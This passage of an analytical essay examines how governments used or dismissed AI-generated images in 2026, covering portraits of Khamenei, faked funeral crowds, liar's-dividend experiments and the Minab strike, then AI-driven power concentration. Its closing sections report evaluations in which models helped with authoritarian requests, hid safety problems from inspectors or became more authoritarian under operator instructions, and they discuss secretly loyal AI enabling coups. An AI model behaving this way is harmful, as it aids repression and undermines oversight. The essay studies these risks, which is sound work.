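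All three portraits could help conceal Khamenei's injuries, because a calm, unmarked face suggests a healthy leader. It is less clear whether anyone presented them as current. People don't expect an official portrait to show how a leader looks now, and governments choose flattering portraits even when they have nothing to hide.

A generated video of Khamenei speaking would be much stronger evidence of false normalcy. Salem wrote for CNN in April, in *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*, that the regime had used AI-generated videos to show him delivering messages. Salem didn't identify the videos or say which officials released them. Salem also wrote that Iranians had still neither seen nor heard Khamenei, which suggests few people took the videos for recordings.

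### Is an old video a falsification?

Iranian media have also published real pictures of Khamenei without saying when they were taken. On 3 June the *Tehran Times* posted a photograph of him walking beside his father, with no date or place (China News Service, *Iranian media publish a "rare" photo of Mojtaba and Khamenei*, 2026). On 8 August the semi-official Mehr news agency released a video on Telegram in which he appeared to be talking to several men. Mehr didn't identify the men or say when or where they had met (Xinhua, *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba*, 2026).

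The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the clip lasted less than 15 seconds and resembled a video from earlier in the year. Analysts cited in laSexta's *Irán difunde las primeras imágenes de Jamenei* (2026) thought the clip dated from before the war. Later that month, the Fars news agency released more footage (Webindia123, *Iranian media releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026). A caption in Hafezi and McDowall's *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (2026) describes that footage as undated archive material from before Mojtaba Khamenei became leader.

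If Mehr left its clip unaltered, the meeting in it did happen, so the video was not falsified. Mehr gave no date for the clip, whereas a caption reading "this week" would have made it a case of false labelling, like the misdated Russian satellite images of the Flight 17 area.

The undated clip was arguably still a falsification, because the timing of its release implied that it was recent. If a worried relative asks whether your grandfather is still alive and you silently hand over a photograph of him smiling, you imply that he is. Iranians had been asking that question about Khamenei for five months. On the weekend of the clip's release, state media also reported that he had met the president. A deputy commander of the Basij, a volunteer militia, promised future footage of him in the streets and with military commanders. A viewer could easily have taken the clip for the first of that footage.

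However, news organisations routinely use undated archive pictures, and Iranian editors had an innocent reason to do so. Khamenei had spent his career out of public view, and most people barely knew what their new leader looked like. A definition of falsification that included every undated picture would also include much ordinary journalism.

One test of whether undated old footage misleads is whether adding the date would undermine what it seems to show. A clip that seems to prove Khamenei is alive and working would no longer do so with a caption saying "2024", whereas a documentary about his youth could be captioned "1988" without losing anything. Mehr's clip is closer to the first case, since it showed little except that he could sit and talk. Leaving out the date was probably misleading and came close to creating false normalcy, but the clip wasn't falsified.

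### Fakes from accounts with no proven link to the state

In early April, a video spread on X showing Khamenei walking into a military operations room with a large image of Israel's Dimona nuclear site. Reports conflict about who published it. Al Bawaba's *Iran posts first video of Mojtaba Khamenei inside military operations room* (2026) names Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, as the first to share it. Payne (2026), in *Official Iranian Accounts Did NOT Publish Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei*, found no evidence that any official account, or one closely linked to the government, had ever posted it. Al Bawaba may have mistaken an impersonator's account for the spokesman's.

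The video is probably artificial. Payne noticed blurred faces, unnatural lighting and glitches between frames, and a detection tool put the likelihood of AI generation at 71.1 percent. Al Bawaba reached the same conclusion, but it relied on the chatbot Grok, so its report adds little evidence. The video isn't an example of false normalcy if a stranger made it to attract followers. But if Zolfaghari did post it as a real recording, it is the clearest example in the Iranian case, because it shows the leader at work and running a war.

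Other fakes used Khamenei's absence to mock the government. In March an X user posted a video of a crowd cheering a cardboard cutout of him. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Iranian Crowd Cheering For Cardboard Cutout*, found that the original footage showed a framed photograph instead. Anyone who counts AI fakes of Khamenei without checking who published them would count this joke together with the official portraits.

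His father's funeral produced many more such images. The government wanted the ceremonies to show continued public support, according to Durham University's *How Iran used Ali Khamenei's funeral as a political and diplomatic tool* (2026), and officials said more than 15 million people had taken part by the third day. The government had discontent to conceal, as security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, and DW's *Iran at war* (2026) described economic strain and social unrest beneath an appearance of stability.

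France 24's Observers team, which verifies social media images, checked two popular images of the crowds at Khamenei's funeral (al-Droubi 2026, *Regime Supporters and Opponents Share AI-Generated Images of Khamenei's Funeral*, in Arabic). The first was a video of a vast crowd at the Grand Mosalla, the Tehran mosque where the coffin lay. A user who often expresses support for the government posted it on 4 July, and it received more than 370,000 views. The dome in the video was beige, but in France 24's own footage from that day it was blue. The video also lacked a large arch that stands between the minarets.

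The second picture showed mourners filling the square around Tehran's Azadi Tower. Khamenei's supporters shared it in posts with more than 100,000 views in total, and several African news outlets used it. A watermark showed that ChatGPT's image generator had made it. It also showed rows of trees and buildings that do not appear in a satellite image of the square from 6 July. Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Image and Video Falsely Shared as Real Footage* describes another generated picture of a procession with the coffin and banners with gibberish writing.

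These pictures exaggerated a real event. International media photographed large crowds at the funeral, though nobody could independently verify the official attendance figures. The people France 24 identified as sharing the fakes were private users, and its fact-check did not link them to the state.

Two outlets hostile to the Iranian government make stronger accusations. The Algemeiner's *The Funeral the Cameras Missed* (2026) reports that online observers suspected state-controlled media of circulating aerial photographs generated or doctored with AI, but it doesn't prove this. JNS's *At Khamenei's funeral, a fixer's lens brings propaganda, not clarity* includes a claim that the organisers routed processions through narrow streets to make the crowds look larger, a form of staging that doesn't require AI.

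### An American arrest and an African captain

In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong that showed her crying after her arrest. She was not crying in the original, which homeland security secretary Kristi Noem's account had posted first. When people objected, a White House communications official replied that the "memes will continue", according to the Associated Press's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026).

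The source of this picture is more certain than that of almost any Iranian one. The falsified version humiliated a critic by showing her as a weeping prisoner, but it didn't create false normalcy, since it neither showed ordinary life nor hid a crisis. The government had published the true version itself, so it evidently wasn't trying to keep the arrest or her real expression secret.

Calling the picture a meme makes it harder to say whether the White House presented it as true. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the word seemed intended to cast the picture as a joke. The administration's earlier AI images had mostly been cartoonish, but this one was realistic. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's work, said that people who are always online would recognise a meme at once, but their grandparents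 might not. When a government publishes a realistic fake for people who will recognise it as a joke, it will still deceive some people who don't.

Burkina Faso has a crisis that fakes about its military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, could conceal. He took power in a 2022 coup and promised to defeat a jihadist insurgency, which has since grown worse. His government has banned political parties, and his army is accused of massacring civilians. Hundreds of fake clips show pop stars and Donald Trump endorsing him, and supporters gathering in crowds larger than the Pope's, according to ISS African Futures' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*.

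The article presents such clips as part of regimes' efforts to inflate their own popularity, and names Rwanda's government and Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces as other early users of AI propaganda. But it says the largest numbers of posts promoting Traoré often come from outside Burkina Faso. The people posting them could be foreigners working for his government, admirers elsewhere in Africa, or people earning money from views. The clips are evidence of synthetic popularity, or generated signs of public support, but they don't establish that the state created it.

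| Case | Crisis concealed | Ordinary life or working government | Presented as current and true | State source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March portrait of Khamenei | His injuries | Partly | Not explicitly | Very likely |
| September portrait | His injuries | Partly | Doubtful, given the AI label | Very likely |
| Mehr's August video | His injuries | Yes | By implication | Semi-official agency |
| "Operations room" video | His injuries | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
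| Generated funeral crowds | Discontent | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| White House arrest photograph | None | No | Yes, until officials called it a meme | Certain |
| Clips of Traoré | War and repression | Yes | Varies | Not shown |

None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions. In Iran, the most explicit fakes came from accounts with no proven link to the state, and the images with the strongest evidence of a state link were the vaguest about what they showed. State outlets may be more careful because they have more to lose from an obvious lie. Or officials may have arranged for some of the bolder fakes to appear elsewhere. Outside observers would see the same pattern in either case.

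### If nobody could detect a forgery

Watermarks and misplaced trees showed that several of these pictures were fake, but better forgeries might contain neither. Even if no expert or program could distinguish a generated picture from a real one, some crises would still be impossible to hide. How easily people can observe a crisis is a good guide to whether a state could hide it.

Almost everyone in Iran experiences the economic crisis directly. The International Monetary Fund forecasts inflation of nearly 69 percent for 2026, according to Politis' *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei Not Seen in Public Since March Amid Health Questions*. Even a flawless video of a cheap, well-stocked market can't persuade a shopper in Tehran that she paid less than she did. It might persuade her that people in Isfahan are better off, unless she knows someone there she can ask.

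A massacre in one town is easier to conceal from people elsewhere. Officials could publish fake live footage of quiet streets there and send families generated voice messages from the dead. This might work for weeks, but families would notice when relatives didn't come home for the new year. Survivors would still know what they had seen, although outsiders could no longer tell their videos from fakes.

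Undetectable forgery would help most with a crisis that only insiders see, such as a leader's incapacity. A government could release a speech every week, in the leader's own voice, about that week's news, but it would still need his doctors and aides to stay silent. Forged video also can't replace appearances in person, such as meeting a visiting president or attending a funeral in front of thousands of people. Araghchi had to admit that he had never met his leader when an interviewer asked him, and a video of Khamenei would not have changed that fact.

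The forgeries would also become less persuasive once people knew that they were undetectable. Suppose an Iranian thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Khamenei is fit to govern. If he is fit, the government will release a convincing video of him with probability 0.9. If he isn't, it will release a convincing forgery with probability q. After seeing a convincing video, she should believe that he is fit with probability 0.9/(0.9 + q). The video raises her confidence to 90 percent if forgery is difficult and q is 0.1, but leaves it at 50 percent if forgery is easy and q is 0.9.

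Al Majalla's *Inferring messages from the Supreme Leader's funeral* argues that a video or audio message from Khamenei would have ended the speculation about him. That is right only if viewers think q is low. A perfect forgery is therefore most useful to a government whose people don't yet know that such forgeries exist. People who do know would have to ask for proof other than a recording, such as an appearance in front of witnesses they trust.

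### What generated images added in Iran

Officials hid Khamenei's condition mostly through silence. They needed only to keep him out of sight, limit who met him and have newsreaders deliver his messages, all of which they could have done in 1986. The videos that Mehr and Fars released appear to have been old recordings.

Somebody made the March portrait by removing other people from an old photograph, as Soviet retouchers did with scalpel and airbrush. AI made this quicker, but any government has a designer who could have done it by hand. Using AI also made the picture easier to expose, because it left a watermark that manual retouching would not have.

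Generative AI may have made more difference to what the government's supporters could do without orders. A pro-government user could generate an aerial view of a million mourners on the first day of the funeral, and a newspaper in another country could print it. In earlier decades, a convincing picture like that required a skilled retoucher or a real crowd. The government benefited from the fakes and could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it had nothing to do with them.

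The technology's most obvious use would have been a realistic video of Khamenei addressing the nation. If Salem is right, the government tried something like this in the spring. But *Unseen for nine months* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported on 3 December that no new photograph or audio recording of him had appeared since the war began, so the footage that the Basij commander promised in August had apparently not come out. Officials may have feared that foreign intelligence services would expose a forgery, or that Khamenei would look different from the fake when he finally appeared. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Salem that his absence also helped negotiators, who could protect themselves from criticism by attributing views to a man who was not there to contradict them.

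### Did exposure cost the government anything?

Altered pictures still appeared in July and September after the March portrait was exposed, and the exposure didn't visibly threaten the leadership. NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* describes a government that had kept power and taken a harder line. On 2 December an influential body of clerics in Qom declared Khamenei a *marja*, the highest rank of religious authority in the main branch of Shia Islam.

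More than 20 of the Iranians Reuters contacted before mid-July raised Khamenei's absence as a concern. A member of the Basij in Qom told Hafezi and McDowall that he believed Khamenei was making the key decisions, but that the lack of even a photograph was damaging morale. A businessman in Tehran asked how anyone could know that Khamenei had not been killed. Both men complained about missing evidence, and neither mentioned fake evidence.

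Salem reports that the AI-generated videos fuelled speculation that Khamenei was incapacitated or abroad. This is plausible, since a forged sign of life gives people a reason to wonder why the government didn't use a real one. But his absence would have caused speculation anyway, so the effect of the videos is hard to separate out. Many Iranians may also never have seen the fact-checks, because the authorities shut down the internet for months.

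The government's reliance on written statements also made it easier to fabricate quotations from Khamenei. In August, the leader's office had to deny a quotation about the president that was spreading on social media under his name, the state broadcaster HispanTV reported in *Irán niega una cita falsa atribuida al Líder sobre el presidente* (2026). Because the public knows Khamenei only through text, anyone can type a sentence and attribute it to him, and his office could respond only with another written statement.

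## Dismissing real evidence as AI-generated

When a genuine recording gets past the censors, a government can still claim that AI generated it. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers gain when people can dismiss real evidence as fake. They predicted that this benefit would grow as the public learned more about fakes, because a warning to distrust video applies to real video too. They also predicted that people would use such warnings selectively, as an excuse to reject facts they already dislike.

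People who dismiss evidence this way may be making any of three claims:

- This recording is fake. An investigator can test this by matching the scene to a real place or finding other footage of the same event.
- So many recordings are fake that nobody can trust any of them. Authenticating one video doesn't refute this, and it is often true that many others are fake.
- The witness does not exist. A meeting with the witness would settle this, but strangers online can't arrange one, and a witness in a repressive country may be afraid to come forward.

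Saeed Ismail, a young man from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Garbled writing is a well-known sign of AI images, but Alimardani and Rigot explain that it is also common on mass-produced textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real. Alimardani and Rigot do not link his accusers to a government.

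### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real story about one of four politicians, two from each main party, who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In three of the experiments everyone read the story as text, and in the other two some people watched a video instead.

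In four experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others saw an invented statement that falsely called the story or video fake. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with silence. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect.

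| Evidence of the scandal | Statement about uncertainty | Statement blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read the story and saw no response opposed the politician. Either false statement reduced this to between 32 and 34 percent. The evidence that people believed the denials is weaker. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question about whether the politician had really made the remark, belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no consistent change.

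The false claims worked much less well against video than against text, perhaps because people find video harder to doubt. But politicians facing a video also made a bigger claim, that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas those facing text only had to say that the story was false.

### Does it work against video now?

Most people in 2022 had never seen a convincing generated video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment from early 2024 with 182 people in Germany. Participants watched a genuine video of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale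 than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

Grohmann and colleagues call this clear evidence of a liar's dividend for video. However, the apology confirmed that the politician had been drunk, so any response that admitted nothing might have looked better. They attribute only 0.2 of the 1.2 points to people believing that the video was manipulated. No group in the experiment saw the politician stay silent or issue a plain denial, so the result doesn't contradict the weak results for video in the American experiments.

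Viewers also reject real video that nobody has called fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real and half AI-generated. Participants recognised real clips only 64 percent of the time, and spotted clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text prompts only 43 percent of the time. On average, they answered "AI" for about 47 percent of the clips, which doesn't support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that video is artificial. The bias appeared mainly with real nature footage, which people took for AI about half the time.

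Still, when a government calls a genuine clip fake, many people in its audience will already be unsure. The task asked the participants to look for fakes, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary viewers. Repeating the American experiments with people who know the video generators of 2026 would be a better test.

Outside the laboratory, a denial can fail if people distrust the person making it. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him discussing the country's 2018 revolution. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies. About 91 percent expressed distrust of his statement and 2 percent believed it. Many people argued that software couldn't imitate overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes, but that argument is much weaker now.

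Mohamed did the same analysis of replies to a recording that really was AI-generated, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order attacks on civilians. Most people rejected this recording too, but only about 10 percent of their reasons concerned AI. They more often cited the person who had posted it. The most-liked replies on X aren't a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that people relied more on who they trusted than on their ability to recognise fakes.

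### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. A few days later Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to Iran's opposition abroad called it AI-generated. The photograph was real. Alt News, an Indian fact-checker, matched the burial site to Minab's cemetery on a satellite map.

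In this case, a government with a long record of dismissing evidence published real evidence, and some of its opponents dismissed it. An AI-generated picture of the burials was also circulating. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, traced it to an account that had openly described it as AI-generated, but others shared it as real. Anyone who had heard about that fake had some reason to doubt the genuine photograph.

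Other people dismissed evidence from Minab without mentioning AI. An Indian lawyer claimed that the photograph of the graves showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic, and more than 600,000 people viewed his post. DW corrected a claim that a genuine video of the school attack came from Peshawar, in Pakistan. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes accusations that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had used a picture of a 2021 attack in Kabul to show the damaged school. The picture was of Minab. The accusers had relied on a wrong answer from Grok, X's chatbot.

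*Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July President Trump said the evidence of American responsibility was "AI", and that internal Pentagon investigations had also found the United States responsible. The opposition accounts were attacking one photograph of graves, but Trump was disputing who had bombed the school, which the photograph couldn't establish. This is the clearest 2026 case of a head of government using the possibility of AI to reject well-supported evidence. It is unknown how many people believed him.

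### A fake picture of a real massacre

The internet shutdown and phone searches during Iran's crackdown in January 2026 left few pictures of the killings. In April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator with a large following, posted an image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January massacres. Fact-checkers showed that it was AI-generated.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake gave the Iranian government a way to cast suspicion on all evidence of the massacres. That is plausible, since Iranian officials have long called such evidence foreign propaganda, and a foreign supporter of the war had spread this fabrication. But Alimardani and Rigot don't quote any official who cited Yakoby's picture, so the case shows that the government could have used it to deny the massacres, but not that it did. The fake also has no bearing on whether the killings happened, and the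 Human Rights Activists News Agency's record of them doesn't depend on it.

### Macron and the French riots

Protests over school conditions and living costs turned into riots across France on 17 October 2026. Donald Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, linked the unrest to immigration and Islamism. Four days later, in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron rejected their explanations and complained that AI-generated images showed events that had never happened in France.

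Macron was at least partly right, since fact-checkers found AI-generated images of the riots. But reporters also documented real clashes, fires and looting. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites an Associated Press report that Macron didn't say which images he meant or how anyone had established they were fake.

The available reports don't show Macron dismissing any genuine recording, so this isn't an established case of the liar's dividend. But his remarks could have a similar effect, because someone who hears that fake riot videos are circulating, but not which ones, may think a real video of a burning street is fake. Popular AI suggests that officials who allege fakery should name the clip, describe a check that others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. Macron's remarks didn't meet this standard, even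 if every image he had in mind was fake.

### Governments that nobody believes

If a government gets people used to doubting evidence, they may also doubt the evidence it releases. In March 2022, supporters of Ukraine dismissed an authentic video of Vladimir Putin as a deepfake because of a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone. Schiff and colleagues mention a more serious case in Gabon, where a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup. A government can therefore get into trouble by releasing a video of its leader looking healthy, which is what Iranians have been waiting to see of Mojtaba Khamenei.

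Iranian media had given people good reasons for doubt before Minab. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found that Fars and other outlets had published a video in June 2025 supposedly showing Tel Aviv before and after the war with Iran. Nearly all the footage was AI-generated. DW also reports that manipulated pictures from the Iranian agency SalamPix reached the German magazine *Der Spiegel* through reputable photo agencies. These fakes help explain why people called the Minab photograph artificial without checking it, though they don't justify doing so.

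Disbelief is most dangerous when a government is giving a warning. During the same war in June 2025, Israel sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran, and many people doubted them. Alimardani and Rigot attribute this partly to Israel's own record of deception. Fake emergency alerts were also circulating, so residents had to guess which messages were real. But some genuine notices were vague or inaccurate, or arrived at night during a communications blackout, which would have caused confusion even if people had trusted the sender. Alimardani and Rigot don't say how many people ignored a warning and were harmed.

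A government hiding a domestic crisis could create the same problem for itself. If county officials call genuine footage of a flood AI-generated, residents may not believe them when they warn of a second flood later that week.

### Is doubt cheaper than forgery?

Calling a real crowd scene fake takes only one sentence, and other people then have to verify the footage by finding landmarks such as a mosque's dome. Forging a crowd scene takes more work, because the forger has to get details like the dome's colour right. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this changes who can deny an atrocity. Casting doubt on evidence used to work best for a state that could cut off networks and seize footage, but now anyone with a social media account can do it.

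Like a forgery, a false denial can help a government even if somebody later disproves it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about war crimes trials. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned his voice. This can help him even if the judges don't believe it, for instance because prosecutors might have to spend months authenticating the recording.

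If people doubt videos in general, a government may not need to deny a particular one. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that soldiers killed protesters in a certain town. She also thinks that a video of the killings would appear with probability 0.8 if they happened, and that a fake would appear with probability 0.02 if they didn't. After seeing a video, she should raise her estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.016), or 91 percent. But if she thinks fakes are so common that one would appear with probability 0.4 even if there were no killings, the same video should raise it only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or 33 percent.

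People can also use forgeries to discredit real images. An obvious forgery does this better than a convincing one, because people are supposed to notice it. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were artificial. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

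But casting doubt on real evidence is most useful to a government that wants people to remain uncertain. It helps much less than a forgery can when the government needs them to believe something in particular. A county government that calls a video of a wrecked port fake hasn't shown that the port is open, and calling rumours of a leader's death false doesn't show that the leader is alive.

### Denial before AI

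People rejected unwelcome evidence long before they could blame AI, and generative AI may simply have given them a new excuse. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." An American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

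Two experiments support this objection. In one of their five studies, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial. The claim raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than the denial did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with about 1,000 people per response, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more. Schiff and colleagues also point out that plain denials may themselves have become more effective because people now expect fakes.

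*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) reports an experiment in which 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine European Union video about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that merely called it inaccurate. Both fact-checks made the video less credible to viewers, by about the same amount, and the effect was still there three days later. Neither changed people's support for the policy. Mentioning AI therefore had no measurable additional effect, although the experiment took place before most people had used an image or video generator.

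Some people also believed denials that didn't suit them. In the Dutch study, the false fact-checks damaged the video's credibility most among people who considered climate change urgent, and so had the least reason to want it discredited. In the American experiments, the denials won some support from members of the opposing party.

AI might still make a difference because "AI-generated" is such a vague accusation. The lawyer who said the graves at Minab were in Indonesia named a place and a time, so anyone could ask him for the original picture. Someone who calls a video "AI-generated" doesn't have to produce an original, and can do so when the video is only five minutes old.

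Researchers could test whether AI creates additional doubt or is only a new excuse by tracking how many people reject authentic images of comparable disasters and what reasons they give. If AI is only a new excuse, people should use it in place of older ones, such as that the picture is staged or comes from another country, and the total number who reject the images should stay about the same. If AI creates additional doubt, the total should rise, including among people with no stake in the matter.

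An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers would show people a real video of a disaster, followed by silence, a plain denial, a claim that the footage is old, or a claim that it is AI-generated. Half of each group would first watch a demonstration of a current video generator. If the demonstration made only the AI claim more convincing, the technology would be giving liars a new way to discredit real footage. If it made all the denials equally more convincing, it would be making people more suspicious in general, and an official could benefit from AI without mentioning it.

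## Secrecy, propaganda labour and the concentration of power

Governments have needed thousands of people to delete posts, write cheerful comments and retouch photographs. Software that does this work saves money, but it may also change who holds power, because a ruler who depends on fewer helpers has fewer people who can stop him. The argument has five steps:

1. Hiding a crisis has needed many people.
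2. Those people can refuse to help, leak what they know or defect.
3. AI can replace them.
4. A smaller group can therefore hide more.
5. Concealment weakens the public's ability to resist a seizure of power.

### Who knows the secret?

The Zhanggong leak shows that this work took many people, since more than 200 agencies in a single district contributed posts. It also shows that such work is hard to keep secret. It is weaker evidence that the workers themselves endanger the government, because the anonymous blogger who released the emails may have been a hacker. The emails also came from officials who complied, so they wouldn't show who had quietly refused.

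A secret is less likely to last when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that the secret lasts the year is 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know it. That is 37 percent for 1,000 people and 95 percent for 50. In reality, people influence each other, since one leak may encourage others to leak and one arrest may frighten them.

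The calculation includes only people who know the secret, and many comment writers don't. Replacing such a writer with a language model removes someone who could have exposed the propaganda, but doesn't reduce the number of people who could expose the crisis.

| People | What they know about the crisis | Could AI do their work in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment writers | Often nothing | Mostly |
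| Censors | What witnesses post | Mostly, with some human checking |
| People who fake official pictures | That the picture is false | Yes for retouching, no for staging a real scene |
| Officials who compile casualty figures | Part or all of the true scale | Partly |
| A sick leader's doctors and aides | His condition | No |
| Soldiers and police who kill protesters | What they did and saw | Mostly no |

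The argument is strongest for censors, because tens of thousands of them have read what witnesses write, and language models can now do much of that reading. But models can't replace the crews who washed blood off the streets of Tehran, or stop the families of the dead from talking. AI therefore reduces the number of people needed to manage information about a massacre much more than it reduces the number who know the massacre happened.

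Using AI can also create new leaks. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", and so gave an American company a description of the operations. A government can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it then has to trust the engineers who maintain them.

### When people refuse orders

Refusal matters most when the order is to use force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, quotes a similar claim that autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans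 carry out their orders".

Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company leaders have similarly relied on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could let both carry out decisions without such people.

People sometimes refuse a ruler's orders, but not very dependably. Members of the security forces defected in only 17 percent of the massacres of protesters that Guriev and Treisman cite. The small chance of defection may still restrain a ruler, because he can't know in advance which massacre will cause it.

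Using language models for propaganda makes a ruler less dependent on writers, but it doesn't remove this risk, because he still needs soldiers to guard squares and arrest crowds. Replacing those soldiers would take automated weapons and policing.

### Epistemic interference

Epistemic interference means eroding people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes it as one of three ways that AI could help put the most important decisions in a few people's hands. Another is a power grab, in which a group uses AI to seize an existing institution. Third, a company or country could become so rich that it can sway governments or ignore them.

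Hadshar worries most about combinations of the three. A group that seizes a government can enrich itself and control what people hear, and one that becomes rich can buy political influence and prepare to seize power. People who don't understand what is happening are less able to stop either group. Davidson shares this general picture but considers power grabs more central than she does.

Some of the interference can be unintentional. Hadshar's list includes secrecy in governments and AI companies, biased AI advisers, and persuasion campaigns aimed at particular decision-makers, but also change that is too fast for people to follow. Hiding a crisis is therefore one part of a wider problem.

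Coups show most directly how control of information can help someone seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because it controlled what people heard, and the rest of the army concluded that it had already won. Like the bereaved households in the flooded valley, each soldier in the other barracks may resist only if enough others will. Suppose a plotter releases generated videos of six generals pledging loyalty to him. The videos would have to fool people only until morning, but the real generals could ruin the plan by phoning their officers, so he would also have to cut the phone network.

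It is less clear that hiding an ordinary crisis helps anyone seize power. Concealing a flood's death toll may help county officials keep their jobs, but it gives them no new authority. Secrecy is more closely tied to seizing power when the hidden fact is about who governs. If Mojtaba Khamenei is too badly hurt to rule, whoever writes his messages holds power that nobody gave them, and secrecy lets them keep it.

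Hadshar gives two reasons why power could become extremely concentrated even if almost nobody wants that, including most people who are powerful today, who would lose out too. Events may move too fast for them to respond, or they may not notice what is happening. The second reason depends on epistemic interference, but she calls this the least studied of the three dynamics and doubts that it would be enough by itself.

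The experiments on AI propaganda give her argument limited support. The most relevant result is that reworded posts changed what participants thought other people believed, because misjudging what others believe could strongly affect whether soldiers resist a coup.

### Do models refuse?

Automating censorship and propaganda removes workers who might refuse to take part, but AI systems could make up for some of that loss if they refused too. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes a test of five leading models in March 2026. Hall wrote 138 scenarios in which a government or company seeks undue control, for instance by spreading disinformation or hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. He presented the requests at six levels of difficulty.

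When Hall asked directly, two of the models resisted every request, while the least resistant complied with almost 80 percent. At the hardest level, he asked for routine changes, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database, to software whose code made its repressive purpose fairly obvious. All five models nearly always complied. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judgement, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the levels.

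The coding result is the most relevant to a real government, because programmers in a censorship office would ask a model to make a filter run faster and would rarely ask it to help hide a massacre. Bureaucracies get people to cooperate in a similar way, by giving each person a small task that looks harmless.

Other tests also found large differences between models:

- *InfoOps Bench* asked models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. The share of responses that avoided spreading the claim ranged from about 9 to 91 percent. Some models invented details that made the claim more harmful. These were claims aimed at foreigners, so the results are only a rough guide to concealment at home.
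- *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple set of authoritarian instructions from a system's operator made models' answers far more authoritarian. Only two of 17 models held up. The country a model came from did not predict its authoritarian tendencies.
- *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites research in which AI agents came across staged misconduct. How often they reported it varied widely between model families.

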